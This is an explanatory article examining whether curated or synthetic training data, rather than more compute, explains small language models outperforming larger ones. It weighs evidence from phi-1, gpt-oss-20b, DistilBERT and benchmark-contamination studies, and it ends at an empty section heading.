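# Better data or more compute: where a language model's new abilities come from, and what this means for testing future models

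## What does it mean for better data to give a model a new ability?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it by running it through a very large body of text and correcting its predictions. In the process, it acquires abilities that nobody programmed, such as translating or doing arithmetic. For years, the dependable way to get more of these abilities was to build a larger model and train it with more computing power. Developers can also change the text. A model trained on a small, carefully chosen collection can sometimes do what a larger model trained on more but messier text cannot.

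An early case involves BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists 14 of these tests on which OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA performed near chance. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and LaMDA has 137 billion. PaLM 62B, a later Google model, has only 62 billion and was trained with less computation, but it scored above chance on all 14. The tests had little in common and included logic grid puzzles, guessing a film from a row of emoji, spotting anachronisms and answering questions in Persian.

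Wei and colleagues named better training data as one possible cause, since PaLM's training text contained more computer code and more languages than LaMDA's. They also named differences in design, such as the way PaLM splits numbers into digits. They noted that nobody had run an ablation of every difference between PaLM 62B and the earlier models, which would mean undoing the changes one at a time to see which mattered, because it would have taken too much compute. The case therefore shows that a smaller model can do more, but the reason remains unknown.

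### Tokens, parameters and compute

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers cut the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its average prediction error is the loss:

L = −(1/D) × Σ ln p(actual next token)

where D is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one in four, that token adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the sum; a correct prediction made with full certainty adds nothing. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One full pass through a dataset is an epoch, and a run of several epochs repeats the same text.

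Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is six because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

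The same calculation gives 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP for PaLM 62B, which was trained on 780 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 5.54 × 10²³ for LaMDA. PaLM 62B thus used about half of LaMDA's compute, and only some 8 per cent less than GPT-3's. But it was trained on more than twelve tokens per parameter, compared with about five for LaMDA and fewer than two for GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens in total.

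That ratio matters whatever the quality of the text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) predicted that Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters, would have performed better for the same compute with a quarter of the parameters and four times the tokens. Chinchilla, the model built to test this prediction, outperformed Gopher. The resulting rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches, is about 20 tokens per parameter. PaLM 62B came much closer to it than either of its rivals did. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having more text per parameter, which is easy to overlook when the advantage is attributed to "better data".

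A small model can also take a lot of compute to train. Meta's Llama 3 8B had roughly 1,900 training tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Developers accept a ratio this high because a small model costs less to run. By the formula above, training it took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's total, though it is less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size. When a small model beats a large one, the result is therefore evidence about data only once someone has checked how much compute each model was trained with.

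### Four ways to change the text

Noisy data is largely unselected text, usually from a web crawl. Curated data is text that developers have filtered, reweighted, rewritten or generated to suit a purpose.

Filtering keeps only some documents, and the rule for choosing them can be crude. OpenWebText, a 2019 dataset, consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up, with duplicates and unsuitable pages removed. The makers of UltraFineWeb, a 2025 dataset, trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model's performance. Both descriptions come from *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a blog post about an experiment that crossed seven years of public datasets with seven years of model designs. Filtering can also select for simple language. *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that small models trained on a filtered corpus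 of simple English matched larger models trained on ordinary English at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

Reweighting changes the data mixture, the proportions of different kinds of text, without changing the documents themselves. The Pile, a public dataset, combines 22 sources, including medical papers, program code, court opinions and patents. PaLM's larger share of code and foreign languages is also a difference in mixture. If the number of tokens is fixed, adding more of one kind of text means including less of another.

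In rewriting, another model restates the facts of an existing document in a new form, for instance by turning a rambling forum thread into a clear explanation. In generating, a model writes text that had no original, such as exercises with worked solutions. Both kinds of text are called synthetic data. When a model is trained on synthetic data, 6ND leaves out the compute used to produce that data and the compute used to train the model that wrote it. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the related example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned by imitating the outputs of an older one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance for about 3 per cent of BERT's training compute, but that 3 per cent doesn't include the compute used to train BERT itself.

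### "Better" has no single measure

All four methods assume some view of which text is good, and researchers measure quality in different ways. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) needs a single number for its equations. One of its definitions is Q = 1 − CR, where CR is the share of the data that is corrupted, so a dataset with a tenth of its tokens corrupted has a Q of 0.9. The paper calls the exact choice of Q "application-dependent". *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) scores documents on 11 dimensions in four groups: the quality of the language, the quality of the knowledge, the difficulty of the content, and its correctness and completeness. A document can score well on one dimension and badly on another, as when a fluent page makes false claims.

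In practice, "quality" usually means usefulness for the tasks the model is later tested on. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that extensions of the older quality measures focus mainly on the data's utility for training. That utility depends on the test. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, for example, models trained on the Pile did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The test was OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile includes patents and program code, which probably help little with such questions. The post predicts that coding benchmarks would give very different figures and reward different ways of preparing data.

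If developers select text because it raises scores, the claim that better data raises scores is close to true by definition. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that the second version of the OpenLLaMA model series began to succeed earlier than the first on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and takes this as a sign that the second version's data was of higher quality. This is a sensible way to choose between two datasets, but it can't show that quality produced the ability, because the score was the only measure of quality. The claim is more informative when researchers choose the data by one standard and test the model by another. If scores are the only standard, even contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, would count as an improvement in quality.

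### The compute multiplier

Suppose two series of models differ only in their training data, and each series takes the same test at several levels of compute. The figures below are invented.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score with noisy data | Score with curated data |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 30% | 40% |
| 10²¹ | 40% | 50% |
| 10²² | 50% | 60% |

Plotted against compute, these are two parallel curves, with the curated one further to the left. The noisy series needs 10²² FLOP to score 50 per cent and the curated series needs 10²¹, so the curated data has a compute multiplier of 10. In general, for a score s,

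multiplier(s) = compute the old data needs to reach s ÷ compute the new data needs to reach s.

Effective compute is actual compute times the multiplier. A run of 10²¹ FLOP on the curated data has an effective compute of 10²² FLOP, because it does as well as a run of 10²² FLOP on the noisy data.

When an algorithm changes, researchers can calculate the compute multiplier from the loss. In Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a gain of 2 means reaching the same loss with half the compute. Loss can't be used this way when the datasets differ and each model's loss is measured on its own training text, because some text is easier to predict. A model trained on children's stories may have a low loss and know very little. Comparisons of data therefore have to use test scores, which are noisier and depend on the choice of test. Measured multipliers for real datasets come later,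 but the curves already show two ways a single multiplier can mislead.

Real curves need not be parallel. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical method with a multiplier of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵. The multiplier can also shrink with scale, if large models have spare capacity and are less affected by poor text. A multiplier measured on small models would then overstate the data's benefit at full scale. If the noisy curve flattens out below some score, the multiplier at that score has no finite value.

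### An ability is more than a score

Most of the evidence about new abilities consists of test scores, and researchers often treat a score as if it were the ability itself. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes the field in general for this. A score is the share of questions a model gets right on one test, under one set of instructions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) proposes a more demanding definition of an ability, as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test items that share a background, a type of task, a way of solving it and a form of answer. By that standard, a model that can add should be able to add any numbers it is given, however the question is worded. If curated data raises the score on one benchmark but not on any closely related ones, the model has learned that benchmark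 rather than gained a new ability.

A low score can also mislead, because a model can improve without its score rising. Wei and colleagues looked at six BIG-Bench tasks on which the smaller LaMDA models scored near chance. Among these models, the loss on the correct answers fell steadily with size, while the scores hardly changed.

Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has, through better prompts, sampling many answers, or light fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Models that fail when testers simply ask the question, without tools or supporting software, often succeed once the testers try harder. *Frontier Lag* (2026) credits this observation to Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It adds that METR, another evaluator, found that results on certain agentic tasks, in which a model acts over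 many steps, differed more between elicitation methods than between model versions. Curated data can also bring out an existing ability. If the data contains many questions followed by answers, a model may only become more likely to answer in the expected form. PaLM 62B's 14 above-chance results don't by themselves show whether the model gained new abilities or existing ones became easier to bring out.

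Wei and colleagues call an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they stress that the threshold is not fixed for a given ability. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models began to succeed at about 2 × 10²² FLOP and LaMDA models only at about 10²³. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) defines emergence by pretraining loss instead of size, partly because small models with enough good data had beaten large ones on supposedly emergent tasks. This definition can account for those small models, but it again requires comparing losses across different texts, which is difficult.

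### Three claims of different strength

*Data Optimization for LLMs* states that careful curation, even at small scale, "can unlock capabilities" that rival those of models trained on much larger and noisier collections. This could mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence. In the invented table, 50 per cent counts as having the ability.

The weak claim is that better data lets a model reach an ability with less compute. Both series get to 50 per cent, but the curated one uses a tenth of the compute. Researchers could confirm the claim by comparing two series that differ only in their data, if the curated series got there with less compute and kept its lead on fresh tests of the same ability. The claim would be refuted if the curves coincided, or if the lead disappeared once the researchers removed contaminated questions.

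The middle claim is that better data produces an ability that a larger run, actually carried out, missed, though more compute on the old data would have produced it too. Suppose a laboratory used 5 × 10²¹ FLOP on noisy data and fell short of 50 per cent, and a second laboratory reached it a year later with 10²¹ FLOP on curated data. To confirm the claim, a further run on the old data, with at least 10²² FLOP, would have to reach 50 per cent. The claim fails if better elicitation shows that the first laboratory's model had the ability all along, or if the later model keeps its lead when trained on the old data, which would mean that its design explains the lead. It also fails if no amount of compute on the old data produces the ability.

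That last possibility is the strong claim that no amount of compute spent on the old data would have produced the ability. A single successful run on the old data, however much compute it used, refutes the claim. Confirming it is much harder, because every experiment uses a finite amount of compute. If performance on the old data stays flat over several orders of magnitude of compute while performance on the curated data rises, that is suggestive, but it becomes persuasive only with an independent reason why a model could not learn the skill from the old text. Sometimes the reason is obvious. For example, a model cannot answer questions in Persian if its training text contained no Persian. Wei and colleagues allow for such cases when they say that tasks far outside even a very large training set might never yield significant performance. The disputed cases are those in which the old text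 did contain the relevant material, but thinly spread.

Scores on a test can stay flat as models grow and then rise at a larger scale, as happened on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 stayed at chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. PaLM, which has the same general kind of design, then scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues report a significant jump between PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B, which were both trained on 780 billion tokens, though the larger model used nearly nine times as much compute. By contrast, they conclude that success on Persian question answering required both PaLM's training data and a model of at least 62 billion parameters. Neither result shows how well a model trained on GPT-3's data would do with PaLM 540B's compute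 budget, which we would need to know to choose between the middle and the strong claim.

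## Which small models have outdone larger ones, and were they taught to the test?

PaLM 62B differed from GPT-3 and LaMDA in too many ways for its results to show what better data contributed. Developers have described some later cases in more detail.

Microsoft's phi-1 is a small model that writes short Python programs. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that it beat StarCoder, a coding model twelve times its size, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) described a network of up to 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU for the same training compute, according to Epoch AI. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and Liu, 2025) presented a Meta model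 that matches or beats Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests, although Meta used less than an eighth as many training tokens.

The compute figures below are estimates. Most come from the 6ND formula, and the text explains the exceptions.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Score | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 51 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 50.6% on HumanEval | Filtered code; textbooks and exercises by GPT-3.5 |
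| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 9 × 10²² | 33.6% on HumanEval (40.8% with a special prompt) | Public code |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion (3.6 billion active) | "trillions" | about 3 × 10²³ | 80.4–85.3% on MMLU | Undisclosed mixture, with a focus on science, code and general knowledge |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | Substantially lower on MMLU | Mostly web text |
| Chess network | 270 million | about 1.2 trillion per epoch | about 2 × 10²¹ per epoch | Elo rating of 2895 in fast online games | Human games, scored by a chess program |
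| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 0.95 billion | 4.2 trillion | 2.4 × 10²² | Equal to or above Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests | Public datasets, resampled |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | See the row above | Proprietary |

### How much of phi-1's lead came from its data?

Gunasekar and colleagues began with 35 billion tokens of public Python code. Much of it was poor teaching material, such as fragments that make no sense without other files, or long lists of settings. They asked GPT-4 to judge the educational value of about 100,000 samples, trained a simple classifier to imitate those judgements, and used it to select about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and another 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. They pretrained phi-1 on the filtered code and textbooks for about eight passes, then fine-tuned it on the exercises.

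The best evidence about the data comes from a smaller experiment in which every model had 350 million parameters. The model trained on unfiltered code levelled off at 12.19 per cent on HumanEval after about 200 billion tokens. Training on the filtered code gave 17.68 per cent after 36,000 steps, or roughly 75 billion tokens, and adding the textbooks raised this to 20.12 per cent. Filtering therefore gave a better score with less than 40 per cent of the compute. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these scores correspond to 20, 29 and 33 solved, and a gap of nine between two training runs is fairly small.

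The plateau at 12 per cent is weak evidence for the strong claim that no amount of compute on the old data would have been enough. The researchers trained the model for more steps but kept it at 350 million parameters. StarCoder, a larger model trained on ordinary public code, scored 33.6 per cent, so the plateau reflects the small size of the model more than the quality of the text.

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports a similar result for general text. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained only on filtered web pages, outperformed Falcon-rw-1.3B, a model of the same size. Falcon-rw-1.3B was trained on the whole of a large web dataset, while the filtered-data model was trained on only 15 per cent of it.

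However, filtering accounts for only a small part of phi-1's 50.6 per cent. The full-size model scored 29 per cent after almost four days of pretraining on the filtered code and the textbooks. Seven hours of fine-tuning on the exercises added the rest, which was the largest gain from any of the data. The exercises were also the data that most resembled the test, since both they and HumanEval problems require writing a function from its description.

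To check for this, Gunasekar and colleagues first looked for exercises that shared a run of 13 words with a HumanEval problem. They found four cases, all coincidences. Then they compared the meaning and structure of the code, which catches problems that differ only in wording, and divided HumanEval into problems with and without a close match among the exercises. They also retrained phi-1 without the matching exercises. The results below use their strictest definition of a match.

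| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without the matches | StarCoder with the special prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a close match | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| Without a close match | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

On the 93 problems without a match, phi-1 did slightly worse than StarCoder, so its whole lead came from the other 71. Yet copying can't explain the lead, because the retrained model solved just as many problems in total. StarCoder also did much better on the 71 than on the 93, which suggests that the 71 are types of problem common in any coding model's training data. Using the loosest definition of a match, the researchers deleted 354,000 of the 879,500 exercises. The retrained model then scored 45.1 per cent, and its lead over StarCoder shrank to six problems.

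Gunasekar and colleagues also had a separate team, with no access to the exercises, write 50 deliberately unusual problems. GPT-4 graded the answers, giving phi-1 52 per cent and StarCoder 51 per cent. A difference of one percentage point on 50 problems is a tie, though the paper calls phi-1's score "significantly higher". The tie is still impressive, because phi-1 used less than a two-hundredth of StarCoder's training compute. It supports the weak claim that better data lets a model reach an ability with less compute, but not the idea that phi-1 could do something StarCoder could not.

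### Equal compute, five years apart

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, five years before it released gpt-oss-20b. It hasn't published the compute for the newer model in FLOP, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the training time. The larger sibling needed 2.1 million hours on H100 chips and the smaller model almost ten times fewer, so a little over 210,000. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at most, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. The total is then

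210,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is very close to GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³.

The two models used this compute differently. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture of experts, which means each token passes through only some of its parameters, 3.6 billion of 20.9 billion. Since 6ND depends on the active parameters, the same compute is enough to train on far more text. The estimate above implies about 14 trillion tokens, more than forty times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training procedure reinforces successful attempts. This taught it to write out its reasoning before answering. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of text quality from the effects of text quantity, model design and the extra stage of training.

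The extra reasoning at test time probably explains little of the MMLU result. gpt-oss-20b has three settings for how long it reasons, and its MMLU score rises only from 80.4 per cent on the lowest to 85.3 per cent on the highest. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the same change raises the score from 42.1 to 92.1 per cent. A comparison with GPT-3 on contest mathematics would therefore reflect reasoning time much more than the one on MMLU does.

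Epoch AI estimates from MMLU scores that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of 32 to about 3,000. The estimate combines the effects of all the changes, so it is an upper limit on what better data contributed only if the other changes did no harm. It also depends on a test that came out after GPT-3. By 2024, when the training text for gpt-oss-20b ends, developers had had years to collect exam-style questions.

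### Narrow skills and missing facts

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games from Lichess, a chess website. They used Stockfish 16, a conventional chess program that searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning from each position and after each move. The largest resulting dataset has 15.3 billion scored moves. The network learned to predict the scores without searching, so it can play by choosing the move with the highest predicted score. If a written-out position is about 80 tokens long, one pass through the dataset covers about 1.2 trillion tokens and takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute.

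Ruoss and colleagues point out that almost every new game soon reaches positions the network has never seen. It therefore has to generalize to play well, and memorization is not a plausible explanation for its skill. Large language models have done worse at chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the network's Elo rating as 2895 and reports that, to its authors' knowledge, no language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words.

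The network differs from a language model in many ways besides its data, though. It uses all its parameters for chess and answers with a number, whereas a language model learns chess along with everything else. A better test of the data would train the same network on plain records of games instead of Stockfish's scores. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes that both kinds of training exist, but results from separate projects don't isolate the effect of the scores.

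Comparing MobileLLM-R1 with Qwen3-0.6B is closer to like-for-like. Zhao and colleagues used their own measures of usefulness to choose about 2 trillion tokens from public datasets, then sampled 4.2 trillion training tokens from these. Training their model took less than a fifth of the compute used for Qwen3-0.6B. But their model is larger, with 950 million parameters against 600 million. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on about 60,000 tokens per parameter, 3,000 times the usual rule of thumb, and a small model trained on that much text probably gains little from more, whatever its quality. Some of the reduction in compute therefore comes from a better balance between model size and amount of text. Better data may well explain the rest, but the comparison doesn't show how much it contributed.

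Other small reasoning models owe their scores mainly to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) attributes the results of VibeThinker-1.5B to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that encourage varied solutions. The follow-up paper, *VibeThinker-3B* (2026), claims that a model of 3 billion parameters can compete with leading systems at reasoning, but acknowledges a clear gap on tests that require a lot of knowledge. OpenAI found a similar gap on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where gpt-oss-20b scored 71.5 per cent and the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1 per cent. OpenAI attributes the difference to the smaller model's size.

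Developers have little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own small models, so these admissions are more credible than the claims of parity. They suggest that a small model can learn a method, such as how to solve an equation, more easily than it can store many facts. If so, small models outdo larger ones only at certain kinds of task.

### The compute behind synthetic data

In several of these cases, a stronger system supplied part of the training signal, at a cost that the 6ND formula leaves out.

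The details of DistilBERT show how much such help can contribute. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained a "student" with 66 million parameters to imitate a "teacher", BERT, with 110 million. This is known as distillation. The models predict missing words, and the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible word as well as from the correct answer. Its main training loss is

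L = −Σ tᵢ × ln sᵢ,

where tᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and sᵢ is the student's. For a gap at the end of a phrase about the beginning of something beautiful, BERT gave high probabilities to "day" and "life", and smaller ones to words such as "future" and "story". The original text would have supplied only one correct word.

DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE, a group of nine language tests, and BERT scored 79.5, which is where the figure of 97 per cent comes from. Training DistilBERT took about 90 hours on 8 V100 chips, or 720 chip-hours. Epoch AI is the source of the other figure, that DistilBERT used 3 per cent of BERT's compute. Sanh and colleagues don't give BERT's training time, but they do give the time for RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained relative, which took one day on 1,024 of the same chips. DistilBERT's 720 chip-hours are 3 per cent of RoBERTa's total, so Epoch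 AI's figure may describe RoBERTa, and the saving relative to BERT could be different.

DistilBERT's training text was no better than BERT's, because both models learned from the same books and Wikipedia articles. DistilBERT also started with half of BERT's layers. When Sanh and colleagues started from random parameters instead, its GLUE score fell by 3.69 points. The score fell by 2.96 points when they stopped training the model to match BERT's probabilities, and by only 0.31 when they removed ordinary word prediction. Most of what made this training efficient came from BERT, and so depended on the compute already used to train BERT.

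A full account of a model that learns from synthetic data has three parts:

total compute = training the student + producing the data + a share of training the teacher.

We can roughly estimate the compute used to write phi-1's synthetic training data and to train GPT-3.5, the model that wrote it. GPT-3.5 wrote about 1.2 billion tokens, and Gunasekar and colleagues list it as having 175 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing the data took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, as much as phi-1's own pretraining. If training GPT-3.5 took at least as much compute as training GPT-3, it took nearly 800 times as much as training phi-1. Counting all of that compute toward phi-1 would put its total above StarCoder's.

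Counting all of GPT-3.5's training compute toward one small model is too harsh, since GPT-3.5 already existed and served many other purposes. A developer who can use GPT-3.5 to build an inexpensive coding model needs to count only the two smaller parts. But GPT-3.5's training does matter to whether good data can replace compute in general, because there would have been no textbooks without a model that took a lot of compute to train. This objection applies less to the filtering experiment, because GPT-4 judged only 100,000 samples.

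A student model can outscore its teacher. On HumanEval, phi-1 got 50.6 per cent, while GPT-3.5, which generated some of its training data, got 47 per cent. Gunasekar and colleagues think this is plausible on a narrow task. The chosen topics and filtered code gave phi-1 more than GPT-3.5's unguided output would have. The difference is about six problems, so it doesn't establish a general advantage.

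### Have the models seen the questions before?

Web crawls collect test questions that circulate on the internet, so a model trained on a crawl may repeat an answer without being able to work it out. Developers often delete any training text that shares long runs of words with a test, but a paraphrased question passes this filter. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

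Outsiders usually can't run such checks because they don't have the training data, but they can write new questions. GSM8K is a widely used collection of school arithmetic problems, published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. People wrote them without help from language models. A second group solved every problem independently, and the team discarded those where the answers differed.

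The comparison works only if the new problems are no harder than the old. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. They showed people four old problems and one new one, and asked which was new. People chose correctly 21.83 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training text predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

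Newer models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the leading models of the time lost little or none. Phi-2, a successor to phi-1, dropped by 6 per cent, so its old score had overstated its ability. But it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

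Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. If memorized questions caused the drops, the models that assigned the text the highest probability should have had the largest drops. The rank correlation was 0.36, so the two were only loosely related. The Llemma models' training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but did not assign the test text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual steps of solutions, which may have passed on information about GSM8K indirectly.

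Developers can fit a model to a test without training on the test's questions. They might train it on similar problems, or save several versions and release the one with the highest score. Removing copies of the test questions from the training data doesn't prevent either.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study this broader kind of preparation in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. "Training on the test task" means using knowledge of a test's form or subject during training, even if no test question appears in the data. Developers began to describe such practices openly in late 2023. Some added instructions and answers to pretraining text, and one rewrote part of its text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly based on benchmark scores.

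The study covers 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided them into those from before November 2023 and those from after it, then fitted this equation to their scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score from guessing. The constant c is the point where accuracy begins to rise, and α is the slope after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

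Every model then trained on the same practice questions, going through them three times. For MMLU, these were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or some 30 million tokens. For GSM8K, they were about 600,000 mathematics problems, or 200 million tokens. Afterwards, θ was only half a percentage point on either test, too small to be statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the practice, and some that had been guessing made double-digit improvements.

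Extra practice might bring all models closer together whatever caused the original gap, so the researchers tested their explanation using only older models. They fine-tuned copies of these models on the practice material. The copies led the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the advantage newer models had shown. Further practice for both groups removed the gap again. Practice is therefore enough to produce a gap of the observed size, but it is harder to show that it caused the newer models' advantage, because most of their training data is secret.

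Another experiment separates practice with a test's format from memorization of its questions. ARC and HellaSwag questions have four possible answers, but the usual procedure doesn't show them to the model as a list. Instead, the tester checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones. When the researchers presented the same questions with a list of options, as in MMLU, the newer models had an advantage about as large as on MMLU. Because the questions were identical, memorization can't easily explain this change, which came from the newer models being better at choosing from a list.

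These findings weaken some of the evidence for better data. Epoch AI's estimate from gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 relies on MMLU, one of the two tests on which the advantage of newer models disappeared. The comparison would be fairer if GPT-3 had first had the same practice. Epoch AI accepts that preparation for benchmarks inflates estimates of progress, but thinks it should make us only slightly more sceptical, because models generalize to some extent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* also lists preparation for benchmarks as a reason the post's figure may be too high, and the reply accepts this as an important limitation.

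"Slightly" seems too weak for MMLU and GSM8K. But the study describes averages over models from 2022 to 2024, and an individual model could still have unusually good data. The results also show that a small amount of suitable text can have a large effect. For a model with 7 billion parameters, three passes through the mathematics problems took about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining the smallest of the newer models took 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 300 times as much.

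### When practice produces a real ability

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating, with good reason, since people acquire most skills through practice. Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess network only on the task they tested it on, and its ability to play chess is real. A programmer who needs short Python functions can use phi-1 to write them, however closely its training exercises resembled the test. Evaluators still have to establish how far such abilities extend, which a single score on a familiar test can't show.

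New questions show whether a model depends on memorized answers. Phi-2 mostly passed this check, and phi-1 tied with StarCoder on the 50 new problems. But GSM1k deliberately copies the style of GSM8K, so a model that had practised only that style could still do well on it.

Changing a test's format can show whether a model has learned the subject or mainly the way the questions are asked. phi-1's performance falls substantially when the prompt contains grammatical mistakes. But a model may also do worse after a change of format because the new format is harder in itself. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tested OLMo 7B at several points during its training and found that it succeeded on analogies earlier when it could choose between answers than when it had to produce one. A fair check therefore gives several models both formats and looks at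 whether their ranking changes, as it did in the experiment with ARC and HellaSwag.

Transfer to tasks outside the training set is the most demanding check. After fine-tuning on the exercises, phi-1 became better at using Pygame and Tkinter, Python libraries for making games and graphical interfaces, though the exercises contained neither. In one example, it wrote a working main loop for a program that moves a ball around the screen, which it had failed to do before. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that the exercises helped the model reorganize knowledge from pretraining, but they give only a handful of examples, too few to show how often such transfer happens.

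To test transfer properly, researchers have to decide in advance how the training and test tasks should be related. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that learn from experience, has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five tasks for training and five for testing. It spreads a set of rules across the training tasks and combines them differently in the test tasks. If the training and test tasks were too similar, an agent could succeed by reusing a template. If they had nothing in common, the agent would have nothing to transfer, so its failure would not show whether it can learn.

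## How much is better data worth when compute and architecture are held fixed?

Existing models rarely differ only in their data. To measure what the data contributes, researchers have to train new models and change one thing at a time.

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and a remainder, which they call algorithmic. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that most of this remainder is progress in data and should be counted separately. One of his examples is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI each earn around $1 billion a year selling training data. He thinks a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data would do much worse than GPT-4, but nobody has released such a model, so observers tend to credit the improvement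 to scale.

Millidge mostly uses "better" to mean closer to the tasks that people care about or, more cynically, to the benchmarks. He expects Llama 2 to outperform Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark measures. Epoch AI calls his argument the best one for the importance of data, but it rests on his experience rather than on measurements. To test it, he suggested taking a training recipe from 2022 and one from 2025, training models with each recipe on each year's data using the same compute, and seeing where the gains come from.

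### Seven recipes, seven datasets

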